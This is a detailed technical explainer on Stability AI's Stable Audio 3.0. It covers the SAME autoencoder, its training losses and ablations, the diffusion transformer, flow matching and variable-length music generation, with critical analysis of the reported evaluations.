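| SAME | 4,096 | 10.8 | 256 | 2,756 | 32 times |

SAME represents each second of audio with twice as many numbers as Stable Audio Open's autoencoder and the same number as the 2023 autoencoder, but groups them into fewer vectors with more dimensions.

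This suits the generator, which first converts every vector to its own internal width (1,536 in Medium). The computation needed for generation therefore depends heavily on the number of vectors and hardly at all on the width of the latent. At Stable Audio Open's rate, a track of 6 minutes 20 seconds would need about 8,200 vectors instead of 4,100, and four times as much attention computation. The *Qwen-Audio-VAE Technical Report* (2026), which describes an autoencoder with a similarly low rate of 12.5 vectors a second, identifies the rate as the main influence on the computation needed to train a generator.

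Wide vectors can be hard for a generator to learn, though, and early latent diffusion researchers thought vectors had to be small. Parker and colleagues cite newer research on images, which found that generators can learn wide vectors if the latent has a meaningful structure. Much of SAME's training is meant to create that structure.

Fewer vectors also make accurate reconstruction harder, even when the total count of numbers stays the same. For *Joint Analysis of Latent Dimensionality and Frame Rate in Continuous Audio Encoders*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sixteen encoders, four of which produce 3,200 numbers a second, divided into vectors of different sizes. With 25 vectors of 128 numbers a second, reconstructed speech scored about 4.4 on PESQ, a quality measure with a maximum of about 4.6. With about three vectors of 1,024 numbers a second, it scored 3.1. Those encoders were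 convolutional and the test used only speech, so the figures don't apply to SAME, but fewer vectors probably make reconstruction harder there too. SAME needed a better network just to match older designs while using a quarter as many vectors.

### From waveform to latent and back

In *Adapting a Latent Audio Diffusion Model to Historical Guqin Recordings*, Cai (2026) adapted Medium to the guqin, a Chinese zither, and cut the recordings into windows of 59.9 seconds, or 2,641,920 samples per channel.

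SAME first cuts the waveform into patches of 256 samples per channel. It then joins the left and right samples of each patch end to end into one vector of 512 numbers, which turns Cai's window into 10,320 vectors. This step only rearranges the numbers, so it loses no information and has no parameters to train.

The transformer resampling block then shortens the sequence by another factor of 16. It divides the patches into groups of 16 and appends to each group an extra vector whose starting values are learned in training. The 17 vectors in each group pass through 12 transformer layers, where attention moves information from the patches into the extra vector. SAME then discards the patches and projects the extra vector down to 256 numbers. Cai's 10,320 patches make 645 groups, so 645 latent vectors. Stable Audio Open's autoencoder shortens the sequence with strided convolutions, which are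 filters that slide along the audio and skip positions.

Attention in SAME-L is local. In each layer, a position can attend to 17 positions on either side, the length of one group plus its slot. Over 12 layers, information can travel at most 12 groups, or about 1.1 seconds, in each direction. This limit lets SAME compress a six-minute track even though its training clips lasted only 4.46 seconds. It also prevents the encoder from relating a chorus to the previous one, so the generator must handle all long-range structure.

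The encoder's output next passes through a bottleneck, which keeps its values in a range that a generator can handle. Stable Audio Open uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) for this. A VAE's encoder produces a mean and a spread for each number, and training draws the actual value at random from that range, which makes nearby points in the latent decode to similar sounds. SAME has a simpler method, soft normalisation. It multiplies each of the 256 channels by a learned scale, adds a learned offset and divides the result by a running estimate of the standard deviation. A penalty $P$ pulls the mean $\mu$ of the values towards 0 and their variance $v$ towards 1:

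$$P = \mu^2 + v - \ln v - 1 .$$

It is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. SAME computes it for each channel over time and for each moment across all channels, with the latter given 0.4 of the weight.

SAME also adds random noise to the latent before decoding it, to make the decoder tolerate the generator's mistakes. The noise is 5 per cent of the standard deviation during training and 0.1 per cent in use. *AudioGAR* (2026), a study of a different system called AudioX, found that generated latents are distinguishable from encoded ones and that generated music scores well below reconstructed music. Cai found that SAME-L rendered real guqin recordings well. But when Cai trained a small model from scratch to produce guqin latents one after another, the same decoder turned them into audio with no recognisable guqin. Those latents were too far from anything the encoder produces for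 a little noise in training to prepare the decoder for them.

The decoder reverses the earlier steps. It pairs each latent vector with 16 blank slots, fills the slots over 12 transformer layers, and discards the latent vector. It then projects each slot to 512 numbers, which become 256 samples for each channel. The last eight layers of SAME-L's decoder use a sine function instead of the non-periodic function in earlier layers, because periodic functions are better suited to producing waveforms.

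The encoder and decoder are about the same size. *AutoSynth* (2026), which reuses the encoders for another task, lists SAME-L's encoder at 426 million parameters, half of SAME-L's total. Generating from text alone doesn't require the encoder.

### Training SAME to reproduce sound

Training adjusts a network to reduce one or more losses, which are numbers that measure how badly the network performs. Several of SAME's losses compare the decoder's output with the original recording.

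The spectral losses start with a short-time Fourier transform, which splits audio into short overlapping windows and measures the strength and phase of each frequency in each window. Short windows show exactly when a drum hit lands, and long ones separate neighbouring pitches, so Parker and colleagues used seven lengths, from 32 to 2,048 samples. If $X$ holds the strengths in the reconstruction and $Y$ those in the original, one loss is

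$$\mathcal{L}_{SC} = \frac{\lVert Y - X \rVert}{\lVert X + Y \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The loss runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The usual version divides by $\lVert Y \rVert$ alone and has no upper limit when the reconstruction is too loud.

Another loss compares logarithms, which brings out errors in the quieter parts of the sound:

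$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = \left\lVert \log\!\left(\frac{X}{\sigma} + 1\right) - \log\!\left(\frac{Y}{\sigma} + 1\right) \right\rVert_1 .$$

Here $\sigma$ reflects how much the strengths vary in the two recordings. Dividing by it sets a floor that adapts to the recordings, so near-silent frequencies, which are often measurement artifacts, don't dominate the loss. SAME computes these losses for the left and right channels and for their sum and difference, which helps preserve the stereo image.

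Strength alone doesn't determine a waveform. Phase is the position of each wave within its cycle, and errors in it blur drum hits and shift instruments between the loudspeakers. Comparing phases directly is awkward because they wrap around: 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together, though the numbers are far apart. SAME avoids the problem with a cosine. If $\Delta\phi$ is the change in phase from one window to the next, the loss is equivalent to

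$$\mathcal{L}_{IF} = \mathbb{E}\left[w\left(1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_X - \Delta\phi_Y)\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $w$ gives more weight to the louder parts. A companion loss compares phase changes between neighbouring frequencies, and a further term penalises the combined error in strength and phase.

A decoder that trains on such distances alone tends to produce a smooth average of all the sounds that fit a latent, without the fine high-frequency detail that makes audio realistic. Brigante, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe this problem in connection with their own autoencoder, and their remedy is the same as SAME's, an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator, learns to give original audio $x$ a higher score than its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The autoencoder trains to close the gap:

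$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{D(x) - D(\hat{x})}\right)\right].$$

SAME is trained against a set of discriminators that analyze spectra, individual frequency bands and pitch content. Training also pushes its reconstructions to produce the same internal activations in the discriminators as the original audio.

Parker and colleagues trained the whole autoencoder for 500,000 steps. They then froze the encoder to keep the latents the same and trained the decoder for another 200,000 steps. Halfway through this second stage, they replaced most of the convolutional discriminators with transformer ones. Convolutional discriminators give sharp results but can cause artefacts, while transformer ones avoid artefacts but can smooth the sound too much. They also mixed in artificial sweeping tones to reduce aliasing, a fault in which high frequencies reappear as false lower ones.

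### Training the latent for the generator

An accurate latent can still be hard to generate. SAME-L therefore has three more losses, which act on the latent itself.

Flow-matching alignment gives the encoder a small practice generator. This is a diffusion transformer with four layers, and it trains alongside SAME on the same task as the real generator, with $z$ as the clean latent, $\varepsilon$ as the noise and $z_t$ as their mixture:

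$$\mathcal{L}_{diff} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v(z_t, t) - (\varepsilon - z) \rVert^2\right].$$

After a warm-up period, training changes the encoder as well as the small transformer to reduce this error, which favours latents that are easy to predict. Blank latents would be the easiest to predict, but the reconstruction losses prevent them.

Semantic regression makes two properties of the audio easy to predict from the latent. One is chroma, which records how much energy falls on each pitch regardless of octave, with separate versions for low, middle and high registers. The other is the level difference between the left and right channels in 32 frequency bands. A single linear layer, little more than a weighted sum, predicts each property. These predictions can be accurate only if the encoder stores the information in a simple form, which should also be easier for a generator to learn.

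Contrastive alignment connects the latent to language. A critic network receives a latent sequence, a set of audio features and a text embedding, and scores whether all three belong to the same recording. Training makes false sets by moving the features and texts around among the recordings in a batch. With $C^+$ as the score for a true set, $C^-$ for a false one and $m$ as the margin, the loss is

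$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\,m - (C^+ - C^-)}\right)\right].$$

The text embeddings come from T5Gemma, which also encodes prompts for the generator. The latents should therefore already be somewhat related to the descriptions when the generator starts training.

### How SAME-S learned from SAME-L

To make SAME-S run on an ordinary processor, Parker and colleagues halved the transformer's width and number of layers, which reduced the total from 852 million parameters to 108 million. SAME-S also applies attention within separate chunks of 32 positions, because software for running models on such processors doesn't support SAME-L's sliding window. Hard boundaries between chunks can be audible, so halfway through the layers SAME-S shifts all the boundaries by half a chunk.

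The small version, SAME-S, learned by distillation, in which a smaller network (the student) imitates a larger, frozen one (the teacher), here SAME-L. One loss measures the difference between the latents that the two encoders produce for the same audio. Each decoder also has to reconstruct the audio from the other system's latents. A further loss compares the two systems' reconstructions. Each of these extra comparisons is weighted a quarter as much as SAME-S's own reconstruction of the original.

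SAME-S was trained with the semantic regression but without a practice generator or a critic. It could learn whatever those two losses contributed to SAME-L's latent only by imitating that latent.

### Which parts of the design helped

Parker and colleagues tested the design with an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes parts one at a time. They trained each version of the autoencoder for 50,000 steps without the adversarial loss, then trained a generator of about 1.4 billion parameters on its latents for another 50,000 steps. They scored music generated from the captions of the Song Describer Dataset, a public collection of captioned tracks. Higher is better for MuQ-Eval, an automatic rating of musical quality, and lower is better for the other two measures.

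| Version | Samples per vector, numbers per vector | Bottleneck | Added losses | Reconstruction error | FAD | MuQ-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1,024, 64 | VAE | None | 0.098 | 0.724 | 3.194 |
| A | 4,096, 256 | VAE | None | 0.108 | 0.651 | 3.252 |
| B | 4,096, 256 | Soft normalisation | None | 0.108 | 1.061 | 2.783 |
| C | 4,096, 256 | Soft normalisation | Flow-matching alignment | 0.103 | 0.593 | 3.340 |
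| D | 4,096, 256 | Soft normalisation | Alignment, regression, contrastive | 0.109 | 0.576 | 3.870 |

E and A use the same number of values per second, so comparing them isolates the effect of using fewer, wider vectors. This change made reconstruction worse, as it did in the speech experiments by Jung and colleagues, but it improved the generated music. An autoencoder that reproduces recordings more accurately therefore isn't necessarily better for generation.

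Replacing the VAE with soft normalisation alone (A to B) worsened FAD from 0.651 to 1.061 and left the reconstruction error unchanged. Adding flow-matching alignment lowered FAD to 0.593, below the VAE's score. The regression and contrastive losses lowered it only slightly further, to 0.576, but they raised MuQ-Eval from 3.340 to 3.870, well above any other version's score. Parker and colleagues added those two losses together, so the table can't show which was responsible. They also report one result per version with no margin of error, so the last small improvement in FAD could be chance.

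Parker and colleagues conclude that the added losses let a simpler bottleneck beat a VAE, and their figures support this for a plain VAE. They report no results for a VAE with the same losses, an important omission because the losses might have improved it just as much or more. The results are therefore good evidence for the losses, but they show only that soft normalisation does no harm once the losses are in place.

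### How closely the output matches the original

To test the finished autoencoders, Parker and colleagues encoded and decoded 446 tracks from the Song Describer Dataset and compared the results with the originals. SI-SDR measures, in decibels, how closely the decoded waveform matches the original. Speed is the length of the audio divided by the time an H100 takes to encode and decode it.

| Autoencoder | Samples per vector | Overall reduction | Speed | SI-SDR (higher is better) | Mel error (lower is better) | Listeners' score |
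|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAME-L | 4,096 | 32 times | 561 | 11.9 | 0.057 | 82.2 |
| εar-VAE | 1,024 | 32 times | 325 | 12.0 | 0.070 | 77.6 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 1,920 | 60 times | 284 | 7.0 | 0.069 | 76.5 |
| Stable Audio Open | 2,048 | 64 times | 300 | 6.2 | 0.079 | 73.3 |
| SAME-S | 4,096 | 32 times | 2,069 | 9.6 | 0.071 | 66.1 |
| CoDiCodec | 4,096 | 128 times | 47 | −0.3 | 0.096 | Not tested |

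SAME improves greatly on Stable Audio Open, partly because it uses twice as many numbers to represent the same length of audio. εar-VAE, an open autoencoder from 2025, is the fairer comparison because it uses as many numbers as SAME. SAME-L roughly matches εar-VAE's accuracy with a quarter as many vectors, which is the best evidence that the new architecture works.

The listeners' scores come from a MUSHRA test, in which people hear several versions of a recording beside the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions in this test included two controls, a hidden copy of the original and a low-quality MP3. Parker and colleagues kept only the trials in which the listener rated both sensibly, which left 36 trials from 12 people. The hidden original scored 97.6, so listeners could still hear a difference between SAME-L and the real recording.

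Parker and colleagues report margins of error of 16.6 to 21.0 points for the autoencoders and label them 95 per cent confidence intervals, but they are so wide that they are more likely standard deviations. If so, the true intervals are around 5 to 7 points either way. SAME-L's 4.6-point lead over εar-VAE could then easily be chance, while its 16-point lead over SAME-S is probably real.

SAME-S beat Stable Audio Open's autoencoder on both automatic measures in the table, but listeners gave it the lowest score of the five systems they heard. A seven-point difference on so few trials would not be conclusive by itself, but Brigante and colleagues found the same order with different material. They used a version of FAD based on MERT, a network trained on music, and found that SAME-S was about twice as far from the originals as Stable Audio Open on all five of their test sets. Small and Small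 SFX may therefore have a decoder that sounds worse than that of Stable Audio Open, released in 2024, though it is much faster.

None of these tests covers repeated use. Extending a track in stages sends the audio through SAME again each time, and the errors accumulate. thepatch's *SAME-L Decoder LoRA (squeakfix_v3)*, a developer's page for an add-on that reduces the problem, documents high-pitched squeaks on percussion. After three extra rounds of encoding and decoding, the number of moments with squeak-like tones rose from 87 to 4,279, and the sound between 16 and 22 kHz lost 6.5 decibels. The developer chose the four test tracks from twelve because they showed the fault strongly, so typical results should be milder. The squeaks are barely audible on a freshly generated track.

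### A smaller rival

SAGE, which Brigante and colleagues published in September 2026, matched SAME-L's listening score with 105 million parameters, an eighth as many as SAME-L and about as many as SAME-S. It was trained on about 10,500 hours of public music recordings, while SAME was trained on 19,500 hours from AudioSparx. SAGE works on spectra instead of raw samples. To give its latents meaning, it is trained so that a linear layer can predict a clip's CLAP embedding from the average of the clip's latent over time.

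Their MUSHRA test used ten excerpts of commercial music. Of 38 participants, 21 passed a check on how they rated the hidden original. SAME-L scored 81.8 and SAGE 81.6, with margins of error under 3 points, while Stable Audio Open's autoencoder scored 64.6. This independently confirms that SAME-L sounds better than its predecessor, by a wider margin than in Stability AI's own test. SAGE was also about twice as fast as SAME-L and had a better FAD or CLAP similarity in 24 of 25 comparisons between the two. SAME-L followed the original waveform more closely, but Brigante and colleagues give that less weight because waveform measures penalise inaudible phase differences.

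They also tested how much musical meaning the latents contain, using nineteen tasks such as recognising the genre, artist or instrument. SAME-L did no better overall than Stable Audio Open, whose autoencoder had no semantic training. SAME-L averaged 0.470, 0.493 and 0.473 on the three groups of tasks, compared with 0.490, 0.469 and 0.481 for Stable Audio Open, while SAGE scored between 0.54 and 0.62. These tasks average the latents over a whole clip, which discards the moment-by-moment pitch and stereo information that SAME's regression losses target. The result doesn't contradict the ablation, but SAME's latents are "semantically aligned" in a narrower sense than the term implies.

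Brigante and colleagues didn't train a music generator on SAGE, so it is unknown whether SAGE would be a better basis for one. SAGE produces about 21.5 vectors a second, the same as Stable Audio Open, so a generator would have to handle twice as many vectors as with SAME for a track of the same length.

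## How the model generates audio of a chosen length

SAME's decoder can expand a latent of any length, so the length of a track depends on how many vectors the generator produces. In Stable Audio 3.0, the requested length determines the size of the block of noise that the generator starts from. Stability AI advertises this as control over length "at per-second granularity". Generating at different lengths requires a transformer that takes the length as an input and a training method that covers many lengths, because a diffusion model trained at one length works badly at others.

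### The diffusion transformer

The transformers in all four models have the same layout but differ in size.

| | Small and Small SFX | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width (numbers per position) | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Transformer blocks | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| Attention heads per block | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Differential attention | No | Yes | Yes |

The transformer first expands each latent vector from 256 numbers to the width it uses internally. It then adds 64 vectors, called memory embeddings, to the front of the sequence. Their initial values come from training and are the same for every track. They don't correspond to any moment in the audio, but every position in the sequence can attend to them. Evans and colleagues describe them as a global memory buffer, so they might hold facts about the whole track, such as its key. Nobody has published an analysis of what they contain. After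 the last block, the model discards them and converts the remaining vectors back to 256 numbers each.

Each block begins with self-attention, which relates the positions in the music to one another. The network computes three vectors for every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with every key, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it mixes in:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{k}}\right)V .$$

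The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $k$ is the length of a key, which is 64 in these models. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Medium runs this computation 24 times in parallel in every block, in separate "heads" that each have their own queries, keys and values.

That formula doesn't depend on order, so the model adds order information by rotating part of each query and key by an angle that grows with position. The score for two positions then depends partly on the distance between them. The model rotates only 32 of the 64 numbers in each query and key, so half of each comparison depends on content alone. The method also suits variable lengths, because it uses distances and has no fixed table of positions to limit the length.

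The model also rescales queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them, which stops the scores from growing without limit. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, needed the same rescaling when they moved an image generator to larger pictures, and so to longer sequences. Without it, training could become unstable and the error diverge.

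Medium and Large use differential attention, which computes two sets of weights over the same values and subtracts one result from the other:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q, K, V) - \mathrm{Attn}(Q', K', V).$$

A position with a weight of 0.30 in the first set and 0.05 in the second ends up with 0.25, while one with 0.02 in both ends up with zero. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, which could help in a long track, where tiny weights on thousands of irrelevant positions add up. Differential attention roughly doubles the size of the layers that produce queries and keys, and the Small model doesn't use it. Evans and colleagues don't compare versions with and without differential attention or memory embeddings, so the benefit of each is unknown.

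Cross-attention then connects the music to the prompt. The queries come from the music, while the keys and values come from 257 embeddings, 256 for the text and one for the duration. The model keeps only the first 256 embeddings from T5Gemma, so it ignores the end of a very long prompt. It pads shorter prompts with an embedding learned in training.

The model needs that padding to work properly. In July 2026, the developer buffett0323 adapted Medium for Diffusers, a widely used code library for diffusion models (*Feat -- Stable Audio 3*, 2026). The first version produced noise instead of music because it blanked out the padding, which fills about 245 of the 256 places for a short prompt, and prevented the model from attending to it when generating audio. After the developer restored the learned padding, the new version and the original produced final latents that matched to within 0.000004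 when started from the same noise.

Each block then adds the signal for inpainting, which a later section covers, and ends with a feed-forward network that processes every position separately.

### How the requested length enters the network

The transformer receives the requested length in two ways, one of which is a duration embedding in cross-attention. The model rescales the number of seconds to a value between 0 and 1, expands it into 256 sine and cosine values, and passes these through a small network. The resulting embedding joins the text embeddings, and the attention weights determine how much each position in the music draws on it.

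The other route, adaptive layer normalisation, affects every position regardless of the attention weights. The model makes another duration embedding, adds it to an embedding of the noise level $t$, and computes six vectors from the sum. Self-attention and the feed-forward network each get a scale and a shift, which adjust the input, and a gate, which controls how much of the output the block adds to its running total. All blocks share these six vectors, but each block adds its own learned offsets to them. This takes many fewer parameters than computing separate vectors for every block.

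Stable Audio 3.0 receives only the duration, whereas the first Stable Audio also received a start time. The size of the noise block already reflects the length, but the block includes extra room for silence, so the model still needs the duration to determine where in the block the music should end.

### Flow matching and the pairing of noise with music

The base model learns by flow matching. As described earlier, training mixes a clean latent $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon - x_0$. This target is the velocity, the constant rate at which $x_t$ moves in a straight line from the recording to the noise as $t$ rises. If $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $c$ stands for the prompt and duration, training reduces the average squared error:

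$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \rVert^2\right].$$

Generation follows the predicted velocity backwards from pure noise. Each step of size $\Delta$ computes

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c),$$

until $t$ reaches 0. Many older diffusion models mixed data and noise in other proportions, along curved paths. The straight mix is meant to give straighter paths, according to *Noise schedules considered harmful* (2024), and so to reach a given quality in fewer steps.

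Generation follows a curved path, even though the training paths are straight. Each training path connects one recording to one block of noise, and where two paths cross, the network receives the same input with two different correct answers. It learns their average, which causes the curve.

A toy example in which each recording is a single number shows the problem. Suppose the recordings are −1 and +1, and the noise values are −0.5 and 0.7. Random pairing might match −1 with 0.7 and +1 with −0.5. The two paths then meet at $t = 0.625$, at the value 0.0625. The correct velocity there is 1.7 on one path and −1.5 on the other, so the network learns their average, 0.1. Removing the noise with that velocity gives $0.0625 - 0.625 \times 0.1 = 0$, which is halfway between the two recordings.

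Minibatch optimal transport coupling reduces such crossings by choosing the pairs more carefully. For a batch of $B$ recordings, the software draws $B$ blocks of noise and looks for the assignment $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \left\lVert x_0^{(i)} - \epsilon^{(\pi(i))} \right\rVert^2 .$$

Computing an exact solution would be slow for large batches, so the software approximates it with Sinkhorn iterations, which run quickly on a GPU. In the toy example, swapping the noise values lowers the total squared distance from 5.14 to 0.34. The paths from −1 to −0.5 and from +1 to 0.7 never meet, so the network has no conflicting targets to average.

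The benefit for real music is probably much smaller. The latent for three minutes of audio has about 496,000 numbers, and in that many dimensions all random blocks of noise are almost equally far from a given recording. For latents with a variance of 1, which SAME's training aims for, the squared distances typically vary by only about 0.2 per cent, so there is little to gain from swapping blocks. Evans and colleagues say the coupling improves both training and sampling, but they cite earlier work for this and publish no comparison of their own.

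Another choice, how often training uses each noise level, has better evidence behind it. The network learns little at the extremes. At $t = 1$, the input contains no trace of the recording, so the best possible prediction is the noise minus an average latent. Near $t = 0$, the input is almost the recording itself. Esser and colleagues compared 61 ways of training image generators and ranked them by the quality of the results. Flow matching with all noise levels equally likely had an average rank of 5.67, behind an older diffusion method at 2.88. Flow matching achieved the best average rank, 1.54, when training favoured the middle levels using a distribution called the logit-normal. Evans and colleagues use a truncated version of this distribution that concentrates on intermediate and high noise.

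### Why short sounds used to need full-length computation

A transformer can process any number of positions, so the fixed length of earlier audio diffusion models came from how they were trained. Training on GPUs uses batches of examples that must all be the same size. The simplest solution is to pad short recordings with silence up to the maximum length, but a network trained this way learns short recordings only as the beginning of a long sequence.

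Stable Audio 2.5 trained on 190-second sequences, so it generates a 20-second clip followed by 170 seconds of silence. The waste grows with the maximum length. If Medium worked this way, it would generate a five-second door slam followed by 375 seconds of silence, which is 99 per cent of the output.

Evans and colleagues tested the shortcut of giving version 2.5 a smaller block of noise. They call this "misused" because the model was never trained for it.

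| Stable Audio 2.5 | FAD (lower is better) | CLAP score (higher is better) | Time on an H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds, full block | 0.149 | 0.389 | 0.85 s |
| 20 seconds, small block | 0.731 | 0.285 | 0.41 s |
| 120 seconds, full block | 0.106 | 0.395 | 0.85 s |
| 120 seconds, small block | 0.201 | 0.382 | 0.79 s |

At 20 seconds, the shortcut halved the computing time but made FAD almost five times worse. At 120 seconds, which is closer to the training length, FAD worsened less, but the shortcut also saved less time. A transformer that can process any length is therefore not necessarily good at lengths it has never trained on.

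DiffRhythm 2, an open song generator, partly avoids the problem by applying flow matching to one block of audio at a time. Image generators could already handle different sizes within a single diffusion process. Evans and colleagues believe they are the first to do the same for audio.

### Training on many lengths

Stable Audio 3.0 still pads the recordings in a training batch to equal length, but only up to the longest recording in that batch. It excludes the padding from self-attention and the feed-forward networks, and computes the loss only on positions that aren't padding. A 30-second loop therefore trains the network the same way whether it is processed alone or in a batch with a three-minute track. Later training stages also exclude padding from their losses.

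The amount of noise also has to depend on length, because the same noise hides less of a long recording. A bass note that lasts ten seconds is easier to make out through hiss than one that lasts a tenth of a second, since the listener has more of it to go on. Esser and colleagues worked this out for an image in which all $n$ pixels have the same value. Averaging the noisy pixels gives an estimate of that value, with a typical error of

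$$\frac{t}{1 - t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}} .$$

Four times as many pixels halve the error. To make an image of $m$ pixels as uncertain as one of $n$ pixels is at noise level $t_n$, training must use the level

$$t_m = \frac{\alpha\, t_n}{1 + (\alpha - 1)\, t_n}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}} .$$

Stable Audio 3.0 uses the same curve with $\alpha = e^{\mu}$. For each recording, training draws a noise level $t$ and replaces it with

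$$t' = \frac{e^{\mu}\, t}{1 + (e^{\mu} - 1)\, t},$$

where $\mu$ rises from 0.5 for short sequences to 1.15 for long ones. A noise level of 0.5 becomes 0.62 with the smallest shift and 0.76 with the largest. Long tracks therefore get more of their training at high noise levels, where the network has to work out the broad layout of the piece.

The formula for constant images would multiply $\alpha$ by 5.9 between a five-second sound and Medium's longest sequence, which has about 35 times as many vectors. In Stable Audio 3.0, $\alpha$ less than doubles, from 1.65 to 3.16. A weaker shift is reasonable because music changes over time, so distant positions give less information about one another than identical pixels do. Esser and colleagues also call their assumption of constant images unrealistic. They chose their own value, 3, by asking people to compare images. People strongly preferred shifts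 above 1.5 but cared less about differences among the higher values.

The software doesn't make this adjustment when generating audio, so it follows the same series of noise levels for a door slam as for a six-minute track. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from training and say that it works well in practice, but they don't report testing generation with the adjustment.

The last change teaches the model to finish a sound and then remain silent. During training, the software adds a random amount of silence, four seconds on average, to the end of recordings, but the duration input excludes the added silence. For this silence, the software uses the latent that SAME produces for a silent waveform, so the model trains on the same kind of silence that the decoder will later handle. Without such examples, a model could learn that music always continues to the last vector, and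 its tracks might stop abruptly.

Evans and colleagues used all of these changes together and report no results for any of them alone. Their test on version 2.5 shows that some change to training was necessary, but not how much each of these changes contributes.

### From seconds to vectors

At generation time, the software adds six seconds to the requested duration $d$ and converts the total into a number of latent vectors, rounding up:

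$$L = \left\lceil \frac{(d + 6) \times 44{,}100}{4{,}096} \right\rceil .$$

The extra six seconds leave time for the music to end and the decoder's output to fade out, and the software can then trim the result to the requested length. The code that buffett0323 used as a reference also defaults to six seconds.

| Requested length | Vectors for the requested audio | Vectors generated | Share spent on the extra silence |
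|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 54 | 119 | 55% |
| 20 seconds | 216 | 280 | 23% |
| 120 seconds | 1,292 | 1,357 | 5% |
| 180 seconds | 1,938 | 2,003 | 3% |
| 380 seconds | 4,092 | 4,156 | 2% |

The 1,938 vectors given earlier for the three-minute house track therefore cover only the music, and the transformer also generates 65 vectors of silence. For very short sounds, most of the computation still goes into silence. A nine-second request takes fifteen seconds' worth of computation, not the nine described in the plain-language guide *Stable Audio 3, explained in 5 figures*. That is still far less than generating the full 380 seconds every time.

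The time saved by generating shorter audio depends heavily on the hardware. On an H200, a powerful data-centre GPU, Medium takes 0.60 seconds to make a five-second sound and 1.31 seconds to make a 380-second track. The long track has 35 times as many vectors but takes only about twice as long, so much of the time must be fixed overhead. TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained models, removes nearly all of this overhead, cutting the times to 0.02 and 0.43 seconds. On the processor of a MacBook Pro, Small takes 0.70 seconds to make a five-second sound and 5.92 seconds to make two minutes of audio. If Small always had to generate two minutes, every short sound would take about six seconds.

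Generating shorter audio saves only a modest amount of memory, because the model itself takes up most of it. In the code repository, Evans and colleagues list Medium's peak memory use as 5.07 GB for a five-second sound and 6.52 GB for a 380-second one.

### Music at different lengths

Medium can generate 380 seconds (about 6.3 minutes) of audio, the length at which Evans and colleagues tested it. Most of Stability AI's documents give the same figure, but *Stable Audio 3 Model*, a guide in a copy of the code repository, gives Medium's maximum as about 4.75 minutes and lists 6.3 minutes only for Large. The guide is probably out of date or carelessly written, since it also lists SAME-L at 1.7 billion parameters, twice the figure in the technical report.

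To test the quality of the audio, Evans and colleagues generated music at several lengths from 424 captions in the Song Describer Dataset and scored the results.

| Model | Measure | 20 s | 120 s | 190 s | 380 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | FAD | 0.196 | 0.145 | – | – |
| Medium | FAD | 0.163 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.156 |
| Large | FAD | 0.171 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.131 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | FAD | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.128 | – |
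| Small | CLAP score | 0.376 | 0.393 | – | – |
| Medium | CLAP score | 0.392 | 0.390 | 0.362 | 0.275 |
| Large | CLAP score | 0.390 | 0.393 | 0.373 | 0.277 |
| Stable Audio 2.5 | CLAP score | 0.389 | 0.395 | 0.375 | – |

The new training method works at short lengths. For 20-second clips generated from a small block of noise, Medium scored a FAD of 0.163 (lower is better), while version 2.5 scored 0.731. But when version 2.5 generated its full block and trimmed it, it scored 0.149, slightly better than any of the new models. Variable-length generation therefore saves computation on short clips without improving their quality.

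All the models score worse at 20 seconds than at 120. Evans and colleagues think this is because most of the short training examples are loops, while the test compares the output with full pieces of music. The result for version 2.5 supports their explanation, since that model also trained on AudioSparx and also scored worse at 20 seconds. A user who wants a loop may therefore find short clips better than these scores suggest.

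The decline at full length is more serious. Between 120 and 380 seconds, Large's CLAP score falls from 0.393 to 0.277 and Medium's from 0.390 to 0.275. Both end below the 0.285 that version 2.5 scored when misused at 20 seconds, a result Evans and colleagues present as a failure. Quality measured by FAD declines less, and Large's FAD of 0.131 at 380 seconds is still better than Small's at 120 seconds. As a group, the long tracks resemble real music fairly well, but they fit their prompts much less closely than shorter ones do.

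From informal listening, Evans and colleagues conclude that the models often ignore the prompt at this length and produce ambient or classical music, because most of the long training recordings belong to those genres. This is plausible because duration affects every block of the transformer. If 380 seconds nearly always went with slow, beatless music in training, the requested length becomes strong evidence about style and can outweigh the word "house" in the prompt. The same tendency would affect prompts like the one in Stability AI's sample code on the download page for Medium, which requests 380 seconds of dreamlike synthpop at 120 BPM.

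The shortage of varied long recordings is still an untested explanation for the decline. Counting the genres of the 380-second tracks would be a simple check, but Evans and colleagues don't publish a count. Part of the decline may come from the test itself, because the captions describe two-minute tracks and a six-minute piece has more time to move away from a short description. Version 2.5's score also fell between 120 and 190 seconds, by about as much as Large's. The much steeper fall between 190 and 380 seconds suggests an additional cause, most likely the shortage of varied long recordings.

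Neither measure shows whether a six-minute track has a coherent musical structure. A piece could wander or repeat the same eight bars throughout and still score well on both. Human listeners could judge this, but those in the Stable Audio 3.0 listening test rated only two-minute music. The best evidence on long structure from Stability AI's researchers is still the 2024 test of 4:45 tracks, which used a different model and hand-picked examples.

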